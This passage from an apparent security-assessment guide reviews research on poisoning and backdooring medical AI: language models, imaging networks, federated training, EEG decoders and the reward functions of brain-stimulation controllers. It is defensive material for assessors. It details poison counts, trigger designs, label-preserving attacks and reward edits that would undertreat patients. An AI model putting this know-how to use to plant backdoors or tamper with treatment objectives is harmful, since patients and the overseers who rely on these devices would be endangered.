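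Yang and colleagues describe the effect on general medical benchmarks as absent or minor, which slightly understates it. The model that learned to recommend dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from medical literature, while its clean counterpart scored 67.7%, a gap of about three times the statistical error. An assessor who had the clean counterpart could have noticed the gap, but 61.2% looks ordinary on its own, and one of the other clean models scored 61.6%.

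These attacks needed a lot of poisoned data. Harm rose with the share of training notes that were poisoned, and in the attacks that led models to recommend unnecessary CT scans and X-rays, it levelled off only at around 75%. Yang and colleagues kept the training set at 1,000 notes, so the number of poisoned notes rose with their share, and the results don't show which of the two mattered.

### Number against share

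To separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data, researchers have to hold the number fixed while they change the amount of clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind so far. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, using more text for larger models, as is done in practice. Each model saw 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

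*SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on one smaller model, with a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden command to one of its software tools. A run counted as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%.

| Experiment | Model | Behaviour after the trigger | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from nothing | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Writes gibberish | Over 20 times more clean data for the largest models than the smallest | 250 documents worked at every size; 100 did not work |
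| Souly and colleagues, resumed training | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Switches from English to German | Poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% | Success followed the number |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complies with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples | Success followed the number |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | Issues a hidden tool command | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | Nothing below 750, even at 49% of the data; common from about 1,000 |

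In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The experiments are quite strong evidence that, for triggered backdoors in language models of these sizes, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They don't show that 250 is a universal figure, since the hidden tool command took about four times as many examples. That experiment also varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so it was a much weaker test of whether more clean data dilutes the poison.

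More complicated behaviour can be even harder to implant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make an agent take harmful actions, in a model that went through several more stages of training after the poisoned one. After the last stage, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts with 0.01% or 0.0005% of the data poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, it worked on 20% of prompts when the model had 32 attempts at each. These were single training runs, and they don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters more, but even the lowest share tested is about three times the share at which the gibberish backdoor succeeded.

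When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia model on clean text alone, its language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers add before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. A maker therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a public model will remove a backdoor or that it will leave one intact.

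None of this covers misinformation that works without a trigger. Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens (pieces of words), would take 40,000 articles costing under $100. This low cost already assumes that the number of false articles must grow with the training data to keep their share at 0.001%. The assumption seems reasonable for false claims that compete with true ones, but none of these studies tested it by holding the number of false articles fixed.

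### Medical images

Abtahi and colleagues state that it takes roughly 200 to 400 poisoned samples to compromise a network, whether it was trained on 10,000 images or a million. This result would be useful to an assessor of imaging software, but the support for it is thin because the only reference they give for the comparison is *BadNets*, a 2019 paper on backdoors in neural networks generally.

The recent imaging experiments report poisoning as a share of the training data. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026), poisoning 1% of PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of small chest X-rays, gave an attack success rate of 98.9%. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of everyday pictures, gave 91.7%. If the researchers used the standard training sets, of 4,708 and 50,000 images, the first attack took about 47 poisoned images and the second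 about 500. The second attack would then have used about ten times as many poisoned images and succeeded slightly less often, so the number of poisoned images measured on one task is a poor guide to another.

*BAPLe++* (2026) extends the work to medical foundation models, using three datasets of chest X-rays and three of tissue slides. It poisons 5% of each dataset, so it also can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Attacks may need a smaller share when classes are uneven. *RPP* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.3% of the data was enough for an attack success rate above 95% when some classes had far fewer examples than others, as rare diseases do in a hospital archive.

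The simplified formula gives a reason to expect that the number of poisoned scans, rather than their share of the data, also matters for triggered backdoors in image models, since these models learn through the same kind of weight changes. Confirming this would require planting the same few hundred poisoned scans in collections of 10,000, 100,000 and a million, which none of these studies did. A cautious assessor can assume that a fixed number is enough, because such an attack would be harder to catch, as long as the assessor states this as an assumption in the assurance case.

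### What to ask about each source

For public web text, the assessor should ask which copy the developer used, on what date, and who could have edited the pages before then. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as placing harmful content online for web crawlers to collect. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training collection. That is well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data. A device maker that downloaded its foundation model often won't know the answers, in which case the assessor should record the source as unknown. The assessor should ask separately about old medical literature, since even PubMed, the main index of medical papers, includes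 treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

If the training data comes from a hospital archive, the assessor should ask who can add, delete or relabel records, and whether a log captures those changes. The assessor should also ask whether the maker trains on a fixed copy or on the archive's current contents, and how many of the notes came from an AI scribe, software that writes up consultations. Abtahi and colleagues warn that a scribe may later train on its own notes and so repeat a planted error. They add that privacy law in the United States and Europe permits some checks across patients, but that most institutions avoid them for fear of breaking the law. It is better to find out before an incident whether the hospital has approved such a check.

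A backdoor like the white square needs wrong labels, and outside labelling gives an attacker a way to supply them. Souly and colleagues note that contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, although researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of web text. The maker should be able to show how many people labelled each record, whether anyone could both choose and label images, and whether a second reader's disagreements are mostly with one labeller. A second reader can see that a patient has pneumonia even without noticing the square. A second reading won't help if the attacker adds the square only to scans that really are clear, because then every label is correct.

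User feedback usually comes in smaller amounts. In the threat model's clinical language model scenario, 100 to 200 of the 1,000 to 5,000 examples are biased, or between 2% and 20%. A team can read every example in a set that small. It should also ask whether one account can contribute an unlimited number of examples, and whether the maker can remove a user's contributions and retrain the model.

### Training shared between hospitals

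In federated learning, hospitals train a joint model without pooling their records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes in the weights to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the result for another round. In the simplest version,

new weights = old weights + (1 / K) × the sum of the K hospitals' changes

When 50 hospitals train a shared model and their changes are averaged equally, each hospital's changes count for 2% in every round. If a technician at one hospital poisons its images, averaging dilutes the effect, but the hospital can contribute the poisoned changes again in the next round. An attacker who controls the hospital's training computer can edit the changes directly, leaving no poisoned images for an auditor to find.

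Coordinators can use averaging methods that discard or dampen changes that differ greatly from the rest. Abtahi and colleagues consider these methods inadequate because an attacker can keep the edited changes within the normal range. That range is also wide because, as Aroua and colleagues note, hospitals differ in their clinical settings, record systems and data quality.

The evidence on how few poisoned samples are enough to compromise these models is weak. Abtahi and colleagues report at least 60% attack success from 250 samples at one malicious participant in a simulated federation, and attribute this result to a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues on instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues say the same paper describes an attack on the language model T5 with as few as 100 samples, and they don't mention a federation. An assessor should check Wan and colleagues' paper before using the 250-sample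 figure.

The coordinator should be able to show that it keeps each hospital's changes to the model from every round, and that it can retrain the model without any one hospital. Some systems encrypt the changes so that the coordinator sees only their sum. This protects patients' privacy, but it rules out both checks.

### How many records to review

Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 images contains 250 poisoned ones, or 0.025%. A reviewer picks n images at random and recognises a poisoned one, on seeing it, with probability r. The chance of finding at least one is approximately

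1 − (1 − 0.00025 × r)ⁿ

If the reviewer recognises every poisoned image (r = 1), reviewing 1,000 images gives about a 22% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance requires reviewing about 12,000, which takes 100 hours at 30 seconds each. That review would find three of the 250 poisoned images on average, which is enough to start an investigation but not to clean the data.

If the reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned images, the number doubles to 24,000, and if they recognise one in ten, it rises to about 120,000. A white square in the corner is easy to see. The triggers in *BAPLe++* include a visible patch, but also noise that a person would probably miss because it changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, about 3%. A reviewer who checks only the labels would have to tell planted errors from ordinary mistakes. If 2% of the labels are wrong by accident, an invented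 but plausible figure, the 12,000 images contain about 240 innocent errors alongside the three planted ones.

The maker can estimate r with the planted-file test from the threat model, but the estimate holds only for the kinds of alteration the maker plants.

Good records reduce the work far more than extra reviewers do. If a log shows that staff changed the labels on 5,000 images after the first reading, and the 250 poisoned images are among them, 5% of that group is poisoned, and a random sample of 59 gives the same 95% chance of including at least one. If all 250 came from one of 50 hospitals that each supplied 20,000 images, about 240 images from that hospital would be enough. A team with no reason to suspect any one hospital has to take 240 from each, which brings the total back to 12,000. This works only if nobody has altered the log, which is one reason to sign datasets.

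### Filtering and its limits

Software can rank the records so that people review the most suspicious first. Aroua and colleagues name two approaches: statistical outlier detection, which looks for records unlike the rest, and influence functions, which estimate how much each record affected the model.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* combines two methods that look for poisoned samples in the patterns of activity they produce inside a trained network. On PneumoniaMNIST, the combined method's AUROC, the chance that it scores a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one, was at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate tested. But it missed the backdoor in another configuration, where the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images.

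Even a good filter produces many false alarms when poison is rare. If it flags all 250 poisoned images in a set of one million, along with 1% of the clean ones, the reviewer has about 10,250 images to check, of which 2.4% are poisoned. This is still much better than a random review, which takes 12,000 images to find three poisoned ones. However, the PneumoniaMNIST attacks poisoned at least 1% of the data, at least forty times the share in this example, and a smaller group of poisoned images may not stand out from the rest.

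*RPP* provides a theorem, while other filters have only test results. The theorem guarantees detection of a poisoned sample only if the trigger's size, measured over all the pixels it changes, reaches a threshold calculated for that sample. In the experiments, attacks with smaller triggers had difficulty maintaining a high success rate, and *RPP* concludes that defences are unnecessary once the rate falls below 50%. That cutoff may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a backdoor that works 40% of the time in a pneumonia detector still causes the detector to miss two in five of the targeted patients.

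A language model could read all of the training text, but it may not recognize what is harmful. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell their clean answers from their harmful ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would give about 50% if the two kinds were equally common, so the model presumably passed nearly all the harmful answers as clean. These answers gave plausible medical reasons, such as a patient's existing illness, and a tired human reviewer could accept them too.

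Some attacks leave nothing obvious in the training data for a filter to find. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who trained a language model to give chosen responses to particular prompts even though neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in its training text.

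## Judging the training data of devices that read brain signals

The sampling calculation for X-rays depends on how often a reviewer recognises a poisoned image. Reviewers are much less likely to recognise a poisoned brain recording. Almost all the evidence comes from the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The backdoor experiments described here were done in the laboratory on stored EEG recordings, and none tested an implant or a device that a patient was using.

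### Why brain recordings are harder to check

Brain-signal datasets contain few people. The two experiments with the fullest published results used 7 to 16 people per dataset, so each participant supplied roughly 6% to 14% of the recordings. Poisoning 5% of such a dataset takes less than one person's data, while poisoning 5% of a million X-rays would take 50,000 altered images. Steffen and Cannon pre-trained their stimulation controller on data from only three patients.

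Reviewers also learn little from inspecting the recordings. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is hard to judge by eye whether an EEG signal is valid, and that users seldom look at the raw signals anyway. Monitoring a patient for seizures may take 24 hours, and labelling such long recordings by hand is very laborious, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021).

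Often nobody reads the recording to label it. A screen tells a volunteer to imagine moving the right hand, and the software labels the next few seconds "right hand". A radiologist can look at an X-ray again and dispute the diagnosis, but a second reader has little hope of telling from a few seconds of EEG which hand the volunteer had in mind. (Seizure recordings are an exception, because neurologists do read them.)

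Brain signals differ between people, and the same person's signals change from one session to the next. A new user therefore normally sits through a calibration session, which collects labelled recordings to adjust the decoder. These sessions are slow and tiring, so developers use transfer learning, training the decoder on other people's recordings and then adapting it to the new user with little or no calibration. This makes the device easier to use, but the patient then depends on recordings from strangers.

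### A trigger that resembles interference

Meng and colleagues say they were the first to plant backdoors in EEG decoders. Their trigger was a faint, regular pulse, similar to the electrical interference common in EEG recordings.

The experiments used three public datasets. One came from people using a speller, a program that picks letters from brain signals, and the decoder had to detect the brain's response when the speller chose the wrong letter. In another, people imagined moving the right hand or both feet. The third concerned the P300, a rise in the signal about 300 milliseconds after a rare event. Spellers use this rise to find the letter a person wants.

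The attacker in this scenario contributes one person's recordings and never sees the other training data. The researchers added the pulse to trials from that person, gave each one the label the attacker wanted, and mixed them with about ten times as many clean trials. They tested each decoder on a person whose recordings were not in its training data.

With the strongest trigger, the attack success rate against EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, was 90.8% for error responses, 86.6% for imagined movement and 98.4% for the P300. The same trigger succeeded at most 8.9% of the time against an unpoisoned EEGNet, so the poisoning accounts for nearly all of the effect. Accuracy on data without the trigger was between 62% and 67%, and poisoning changed it by less than one percentage point. With the weakest trigger, the attack success rate stayed below 17% on all three datasets.

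The attack required few poisoned trials. On the P300 data, poisoning 1% of the trials, or about 58, gave the attack an average success rate of 80% against EEGNet. On the other two datasets, the attacker had to poison 6%, roughly 100 to 130 trials, to reach 60%. The attacker did not have to know when a trial began, and the usual filtering did not remove the trigger.

Two of the results need more caution than Meng and colleagues give them. In an older type of P300 decoder, the weakest trigger reduced clean accuracy from 63.8% to 48.0%, which an ordinary test would catch, although they write that clean accuracy stayed very close to normal. They also describe a traditional decoder of imagined movement as more resilient, because attack success reached only 37.5% when every electrode carried the pulse, but it rose above 60% in a test where only some of them did. Guessing between the two classes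 would be right 50% of the time, and that decoder was right in only 54% of clean trials before poisoning and about 50% afterwards, so its resistance is poor evidence about any decoder good enough to use.

Meng and colleagues tried no defence, and they left a test on real hardware to later work.

### A trigger in the signal processing

*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) uses a spatial filter, a fixed rule for mixing the signals from different electrodes, as the backdoor's trigger. The researchers applied the filter to a small share of the training trials, and the backdoor then responded whenever new trials went through the same filter. They report that the attack worked on three datasets, each from a different type of brain-computer interface, but they did not try any defences.

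This attack gives an assessor another component to check, the signal-processing software. Bagley and colleagues note that the attack takes place in the signal processing, not in the raw signal, so the software's supplier could introduce it. An extra spatial filter would not look out of place, because EEG decoders ordinarily use such filters.

### Recordings borrowed from other people

The experiment that matters most to a device maker is about transfer learning. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) poisoned 5% of the recordings from one group of people, trained a decoder on the group's recordings and tested it on someone outside the group. They used four public datasets and three neural networks.

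Before training, they aligned the recordings, which is a common way to make different people's signals comparable. Let X be one trial, written as a table with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment. For each person, alignment computes

R = the average of X Xᵀ over that person's trials

and replaces every trial with

R^(−1/2) X

After this step, the signals at different electrodes are related in the same way, on average, for every person. The step doesn't scramble a trigger, because all of a person's trials are multiplied by the same matrix, so a pattern that the poisoned trials shared before alignment is still shared afterwards.

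The table gives the results for EEGNet when the researchers chose the poisoned trials at random. They counted success only on trials that the decoder classified correctly without the trigger, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate the figures. The last column shows the results after they retrained the whole poisoned network on clean, labelled trials that made up 20% of the new user's recordings.

| Recordings | People | Clean accuracy, before and after poisoning | Attack success, unpoisoned | Attack success, poisoned | Calibration trials | Attack success after calibration |
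|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 8 | 62.5%, 62.0% | 0.4% | 83.2% | about 660 | 11.0% |
| Error responses | 16 | 64.9%, 63.7% | 1.5% | 78.1% | 68 | 61.4% |
| Imagined hand movement, first set | 9 | 75.7%, 75.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | about 29 | 72.7% |
| Imagined hand movement, second set | 7 | 63.8%, 67.1% | 0.7% | 73.4% | 40 | 45.6% |

Calibration lowered attack success on every dataset but did not remove the backdoor from any of them. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which retraining a whole network on clean data almost eliminated the backdoor, while retraining only the last layer left it working. For EEG, even retraining the whole network was often not enough.

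The researchers suggest that calibration masked the fainter triggers more easily. The number of calibration trials may also matter, since the P300 users supplied about 660 each and the users in the first movement set only about 29. When the researchers varied the amount of calibration data on that movement set, attack success remained high, but each person had only 144 trials in total. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. A maker that advertises a quick calibration should assume that it gives less protection until tests show otherwise.

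An attacker who prepares a dataset can also choose which trials to alter. Careful selection raised the average success rate of attacks on EEGNet from 82.8% to 92.7% before calibration and from 47.7% to 68.7% after it. The attacker did not need to know which network the maker would use.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the recordings to the training set, generally gave no significant protection. Shifting the frequencies reduced attack success from 61.6% to 34.4% for one network on the first movement dataset, but adding noise raised it from 31.8% to 56.6% for another network on the P300 data.

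The type of decoder made a larger difference. With randomly chosen poison, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against a conventional decoder of imagined movement, built from a spatial filter and a simple classifier. The decoder's clean accuracy was 71.5% on one dataset and 79.0% on the other, so its resistance is more meaningful than the resistance Meng and colleagues found. A conventional decoder of the P300 was not resistant, and the trigger worked in 91.8% of trials. Still, a maker that has a conventional decoder of similar accuracy should explain why it prefers a neural network.

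Averages also don't show how results differ between people. On the P300 data, the attack worked almost every time on some users and clearly less often on others. A maker that tests for a backdoor on only one or two volunteers could miss it if the attack works poorly on them.

In one variation, the new user's task was partly different from the one in the source data. The alignment in this variation used a separate matrix for each class. Attack success for EEGNet and a larger network was only 19% to 29%, even with 20% of the data poisoned. Jiang and colleagues think the separate matrices distorted the trigger. Nobody has developed this into a defence, and an attacker who knew about the alignment step might adapt to it.

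### Poisoned trials that keep their labels

In the narrow-pulse and transfer-learning experiments, the researchers relabelled the poisoned trials. A device maker with the original record of what the screen showed, and when, could compare it with the training labels and find the changes.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Professor X*, designed an attack that does not leave this clue, because the poisoned trials keep their correct labels. They tested it on three EEG tasks and present it as able to steer the decoder to any output the attacker wants, whereas most earlier attacks had a single target. Bagley and colleagues write that this type of attack alters only the signal's frequency content, and that the altered trials look the same as clean ones and pass both label checks and frequency inspection.

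*Spatialspectral-Backdoor* also works on the frequency content and selects the electrodes most sensitive to the task. It reports an average attack success rate of 97.12% and a clean accuracy of 85.16% on public competition data. That accuracy is well above the figures in the table, which suggests that backdoors are not confined to decoders with low accuracy, although accuracies cannot be compared directly across datasets.

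Averaging trials may let a reviewer see a trigger that is invisible in a single trial. Jiang and colleagues mention that averaging many poisoned trials might expose their trigger, because the pattern repeats while the rest of the signal varies. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people supply 100 trials each, and that the trigger is half the size of the signal's ordinary variation and always falls at the same point in the trial.

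If the attacker poisons all 100 trials from one person, that person's average contains the full trigger, while averaging reduces the noise to a tenth of its level in a single trial. The trigger is then five times as large as the noise. In the average of all 1,000 trials, it is only about 1.6 times as large and easy to miss. If the attacker instead poisons ten trials from each person, the trigger in each person's average is half as large as the noise, which makes it too small to see.

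Averaging each participant's data is therefore worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort and would expose a careless attacker. But random timing blurs the pattern in the average, and Meng's and Jiang's teams both showed that backdoors still work with random timing.

### Public pre-trained models

EEG foundation models take the reuse of other people's data a step further, because the maker may never see the recordings behind them.

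None of the works cited here plants a backdoor in an EEG foundation model. Two from 2026 examine other risks. In *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), the attacker has a public EEG model and a small set of labelled recordings but no access to the private decoder built from that model. Inputs altered using the public model also fooled the private decoders, including those in which the whole network had been fine-tuned. The experiments covered three EEG tasks and four public models. The public models had not been tampered with, so this is an attack on a device in use, but it means that an attacker can use even an untampered checkpoint to develop attacks on decoders built from it. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) concerns privacy, specifically what someone could learn about a recording from the numbers a foundation model computes from it.

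The closest evidence on tampered checkpoints is the calibration test by Jiang and colleagues, in which the network already contained a backdoor when it received the new user's data. However, their networks were much smaller than a foundation model. Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough, but they studied language models. Bagley and colleagues acknowledge that this finding may not apply to brain signals, but advise developers to assume it does for brain-signal models that are also transformers until someone shows otherwise. This is a sensible planning assumption, provided the assurance case records it as an assumption.

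### From scalp recordings to implants

There is far more research on EEG than on signals from inside the skull. In December 2021, Wu and colleagues counted about 155,000 publications with EEG in the title and 4,340 for the electrocorticogram, which electrodes record from the surface of the brain. Public data is likewise easier to find for EEG, which probably explains why security researchers work on it.

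The experiments are good evidence that several kinds of EEG decoder can learn a backdoor from a modest number of trials. There is less independent replication than one might expect from the number of papers, because Meng's and Jiang's studies come from the same laboratory in Wuhan. Liu and colleagues work separately, in Shanghai.

Most of these decoders chose between two classes for a trial lasting one to three seconds. An implanted speech decoder has many possible outputs, and an implanted movement decoder produces a continuous stream of them, so a single attack success rate would not describe the harm. Tests on stored recordings also cannot show how a patient using the device would react to seeing the cursor or glove go wrong. The patient might correct the error, or might change their brain activity in trying to.

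Scalp and implanted electrodes also record different signals. A pulse that passes for interference on the scalp might stand out in a cleaner recording from inside the skull, or it might give the decoder a clearer pattern to learn. Delivering a trigger to an implant is probably harder, as Bagley and colleagues expect for spoofed signals generally, but altering implant recordings in a training archive is no harder than altering scalp recordings.

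A controller like Steffen and Cannon's would need a different attack. Its training data has no labels to change, so an attacker would have to alter the recordings themselves. The EEG experiments with relabelled trials cannot show how well that would work. (An attacker could also tamper with the controller's objective or weights and leave the data alone.)

For the invented stimulator in the threat model, this leaves the two sources of recordings near the top of the list, since attackers can still easily get the access they need. But this does not support an estimate of how often an attack would succeed, so entering 83% or 97% from an EEG paper in the risk file would be a mistake.

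### What to ask the maker

The assessor should ask for records and test results. A description of the maker's policy is not enough.

| Subject | Question | What a satisfactory answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Source recordings | Whose recordings did you use, and how much did each person supply? | The site, date and number of trials for each participant, and proof that the maker can retrain without any one of them |
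| Source recordings | Where did the labels come from? | The original timing record, stored apart from the training set, and the result of comparing the two |
| Source recordings | Who examined the signals? | Averages and frequency plots for each participant, and the share of deliberately planted triggers that reviewers found |
| Source recordings | Which software filtered them? | The exact version and settings, and confirmation that the device uses the same ones |
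| Calibration | How many trials does it use, and which weights does it change? | Both figures, and attack success before and after calibration in a test copy with a known backdoor, reported for each test user |
| Calibration | Who can start a session or edit its recordings? | Named roles, a log of every session, and a way to restore the previous decoder |
| Calibration | How do you investigate a decoder that gets worse? | Stored recordings from earlier sessions, on which staff can compare the old and new decoders |
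| Borrowed checkpoint | Who trained it, and on what? | The publisher, the exact version and a list of datasets, with gaps marked as unknown |
| Borrowed checkpoint | What does the device gain from it? | Results for a decoder trained without it, and for a conventional decoder |
| All three | Which evidence comes from this type of electrode and this task? | Separate lists for scalp recordings, implanted electrodes and live use |

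Bagley and colleagues write that existing drift detectors cannot tell the natural drift of brain signals from a deliberate, gradual attack, which is why the question about a decoder that gets worse is included. Old recordings can partly help. If the old decoder still performs well on them and the new one does not, changes in the patient's brain cannot fully explain the decline.

Reviewers cannot answer any of these questions from good test accuracy. After Jiang and colleagues poisoned the data, EEGNet's clean accuracy on the second set of imagined hand movements rose from 63.8% to 67.1%.

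## Checking the training objective, the training code and the delivered weights

The maker of the invented stimulator could check every training recording and still ship a decoder that undertreats patients, if somebody changed the training objective, the code that applies it or the file of weights that training produced. Far fewer people have access to these than can add a recording, but a change to any of them reaches all 2,000 implants.

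### How an objective steers a controller

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve a score, which engineers call a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. It does not adjust them for anything the score leaves out.

For a stimulator the score usually has one part for symptoms and one for current, because current drains the battery and can cause side effects. Suppose the symptom signal in the invented stimulator is

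b = 10 − 2u

where u is the current in mA, and the controller chooses the current that makes

b² + λu²

as small as possible. The number λ is the price of current. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = 20 / (4 + λ)

With λ = 1, the best current is 4 mA and the symptom signal b falls to 2. With λ = 6, the best current is 2 mA and b is 6. The patient gets half the current and has three times the symptom signal, yet both currents are within the permitted 0 to 5 mA. The controller also correctly minimizes the objective it was given, which at λ = 6 is 60 for 2 mA and 100 for 4 mA.

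An attacker could weaken treatment without changing λ. A calibration factor that halves the recorded symptom signal has the same effect as raising λ from 1 to 4, which lowers the current to 2.5 mA. If the controller counted only the part of b above 6, as Steffen and Cannon count only beta activity above a threshold, it would set the current to 1.6 mA and leave b at 6.8. Lowering λ to zero raises the current to 5 mA.

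Steffen and Cannon's safety limits protect a patient from too much stimulation, but they would allow the drop from 4 mA to 2 mA. Their program also has an upper limit on predicted beta activity, which would help here, but the program relaxes that limit whenever it cannot meet it.

The engineers who tune the controller could make such a change, as could anyone else who can edit its settings file. The only trace may be one altered number in the file's history, with a plausible note about battery life. A reviewer can ask why each constant has its value, who approved it and how it affects symptoms.

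The reviewer can also infer λ from the controller's behaviour. In the toy example λ = 20/u − 4, so a controller that settles on 2 mA has a λ of 6, even if the settings file lists a different value. This formula assumes a straight-line response, which real patients don't have. A maker could still train a second controller from the written specification and run both controllers in the same simulator. A consistent difference in current would need an explanation.

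### Rewards in published stimulation controllers

None of the works cited here reports tampering with a stimulator's objective, in a patient or in simulation, although a wider search might find one that does. But several research teams have published their full reward functions, so anyone can work out what a change would do.

In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a learned controller in four patients who had a research-only Medtronic implant. A neural network on a tablet chose a new amplitude every two seconds, between zero and the level clinicians had set for continuous stimulation. It learned from logs of earlier clinic visits by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to favour actions that earn more reward. Steffen and Cannon's later statement that closed-loop stimulation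 in patients had used only simple control rules is therefore wrong.

The reward at each step was

−0.3 × a, if beta activity was below a threshold

−1 − 0.3 × a, if it was not

where a is the share of the clinicians' amplitude. Full stimulation that works earns −0.3. No stimulation, with beta activity still high, earns −1, so the controller does better by treating. If somebody changed 0.3 to 1.5, full stimulation would earn −1.5, and the controller would do better by leaving a patient untreated whenever that patient needed more than two-thirds of the amplitude.

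The untampered controller used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous stimulation. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on most other measures and concluded that they were about equally effective. A test with four patients and sessions of 5 to 20 minutes could miss a moderate loss of effectiveness, so a maker cannot rely on a similar trial to expose a tampered objective.

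Gao and colleagues collected three measures that are not part of the training reward: how fast the patient could open and close a hand, the patient's own rating, and tremor recorded by a smartwatch. These are useful to a reviewer because editing the training reward does not change how they are calculated.

Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, designed a reward that is harder to subvert. They worked in a simulation of a rat's brain. While beta activity is above the threshold, the reward is negative and energy plays no part in it. Below the threshold, the reward is

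T × (1 − α × E / E_max)

where T is a fixed positive number, E is the stimulation energy, with E / E_max capped at 1, and α sets how much saving energy counts. As long as α is between 0 and 1, this cannot fall below zero, so at any given step successful treatment earns more than leaving the symptoms alone. An attacker who wanted undertreatment would have to raise the threshold, push α above 1 or rewrite the formula, and a reviewer can check for all three quickly.

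A sound reward does not ensure that the trained network will treat the patient. Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of network with this reward, without any tampering. One delivered 80.0% less charge than continuous stimulation and kept beta activity 85.9% below the untreated level during the simulated Parkinson's periods. Another effectively stopped stimulating, which cut the charge by 94.8% but did not reduce beta activity. The third ran at its maximum settings the whole time.

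The comparison was a single run, but a reviewer who ranked the three by charge saved would have picked the one that gave no treatment. *A Metric for Evaluating and Comparing Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Algorithms* (2016) proposes scoring power savings together with changes in symptoms, which avoids this mistake. The result also means that very low stimulation from a controller is not by itself evidence of an attack.

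These two designs use the reward during training, and the finished controller does not have to contain it. *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Gupta, Carter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that instead learns while in use. It tries 31 settings, including no stimulation, and in under two minutes settles on the one with the highest reward. The reward weights beta activity at −0.7, pauses in stimulation at 0.1 and energy at −0.2. The team ran the controller on small microcontrollers connected to a simulated brain.

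In a device of this kind, the implant stores the three numbers, so a tampered update could change them and alter the treatment within minutes, without retraining. But a clinician can read and check three numbers, just like the thresholds in approved stimulators. Gupta and colleagues also let the patient reject a setting that causes discomfort, and in a simulation the controller then moved to its second-ranked setting. This would give a patient only limited protection, because the controller would still rank the remaining settings by the tampered reward.

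Gupta and colleagues write that commercial devices do not yet use reinforcement learning, and that most adaptive stimulators on the market use fixed rules or support vector machines (a simple kind of learned classifier). They name no examples, so an assessor should ask each maker which method its device uses.

### Poisoned rewards and human feedback

Attackers in other fields have succeeded with much less access than an engineer who can edit the formula. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made programs perform badly on simulated control tasks by corrupting the reward in a small fraction of training steps, without knowing which learning method the programs used. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) steered programs towards behaviour the attacker had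 chosen.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) derives a size of reward change below which no attack can succeed and a larger size above which an attack is feasible. A maker might use the lower figure to decide how much error in the reward signal it can tolerate, but none of the works cited here calculates it for a stimulator. The figure also offers no protection against someone who edits the reward function, since that person can make the change as large as they like.

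Altered rewards can plant a backdoor too. *SleeperNets* (2024) reports high attack success with under 0.05% of training steps poisoned. If that rate carried over to a stimulator trained on a million one-second steps, the attacker would need to alter fewer than 500 steps, or about eight minutes of signal. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates a reinforcement-learning backdoor with a printable trigger on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The test used a physical device, but a robot that responds to a printed pattern is very different from an implant.

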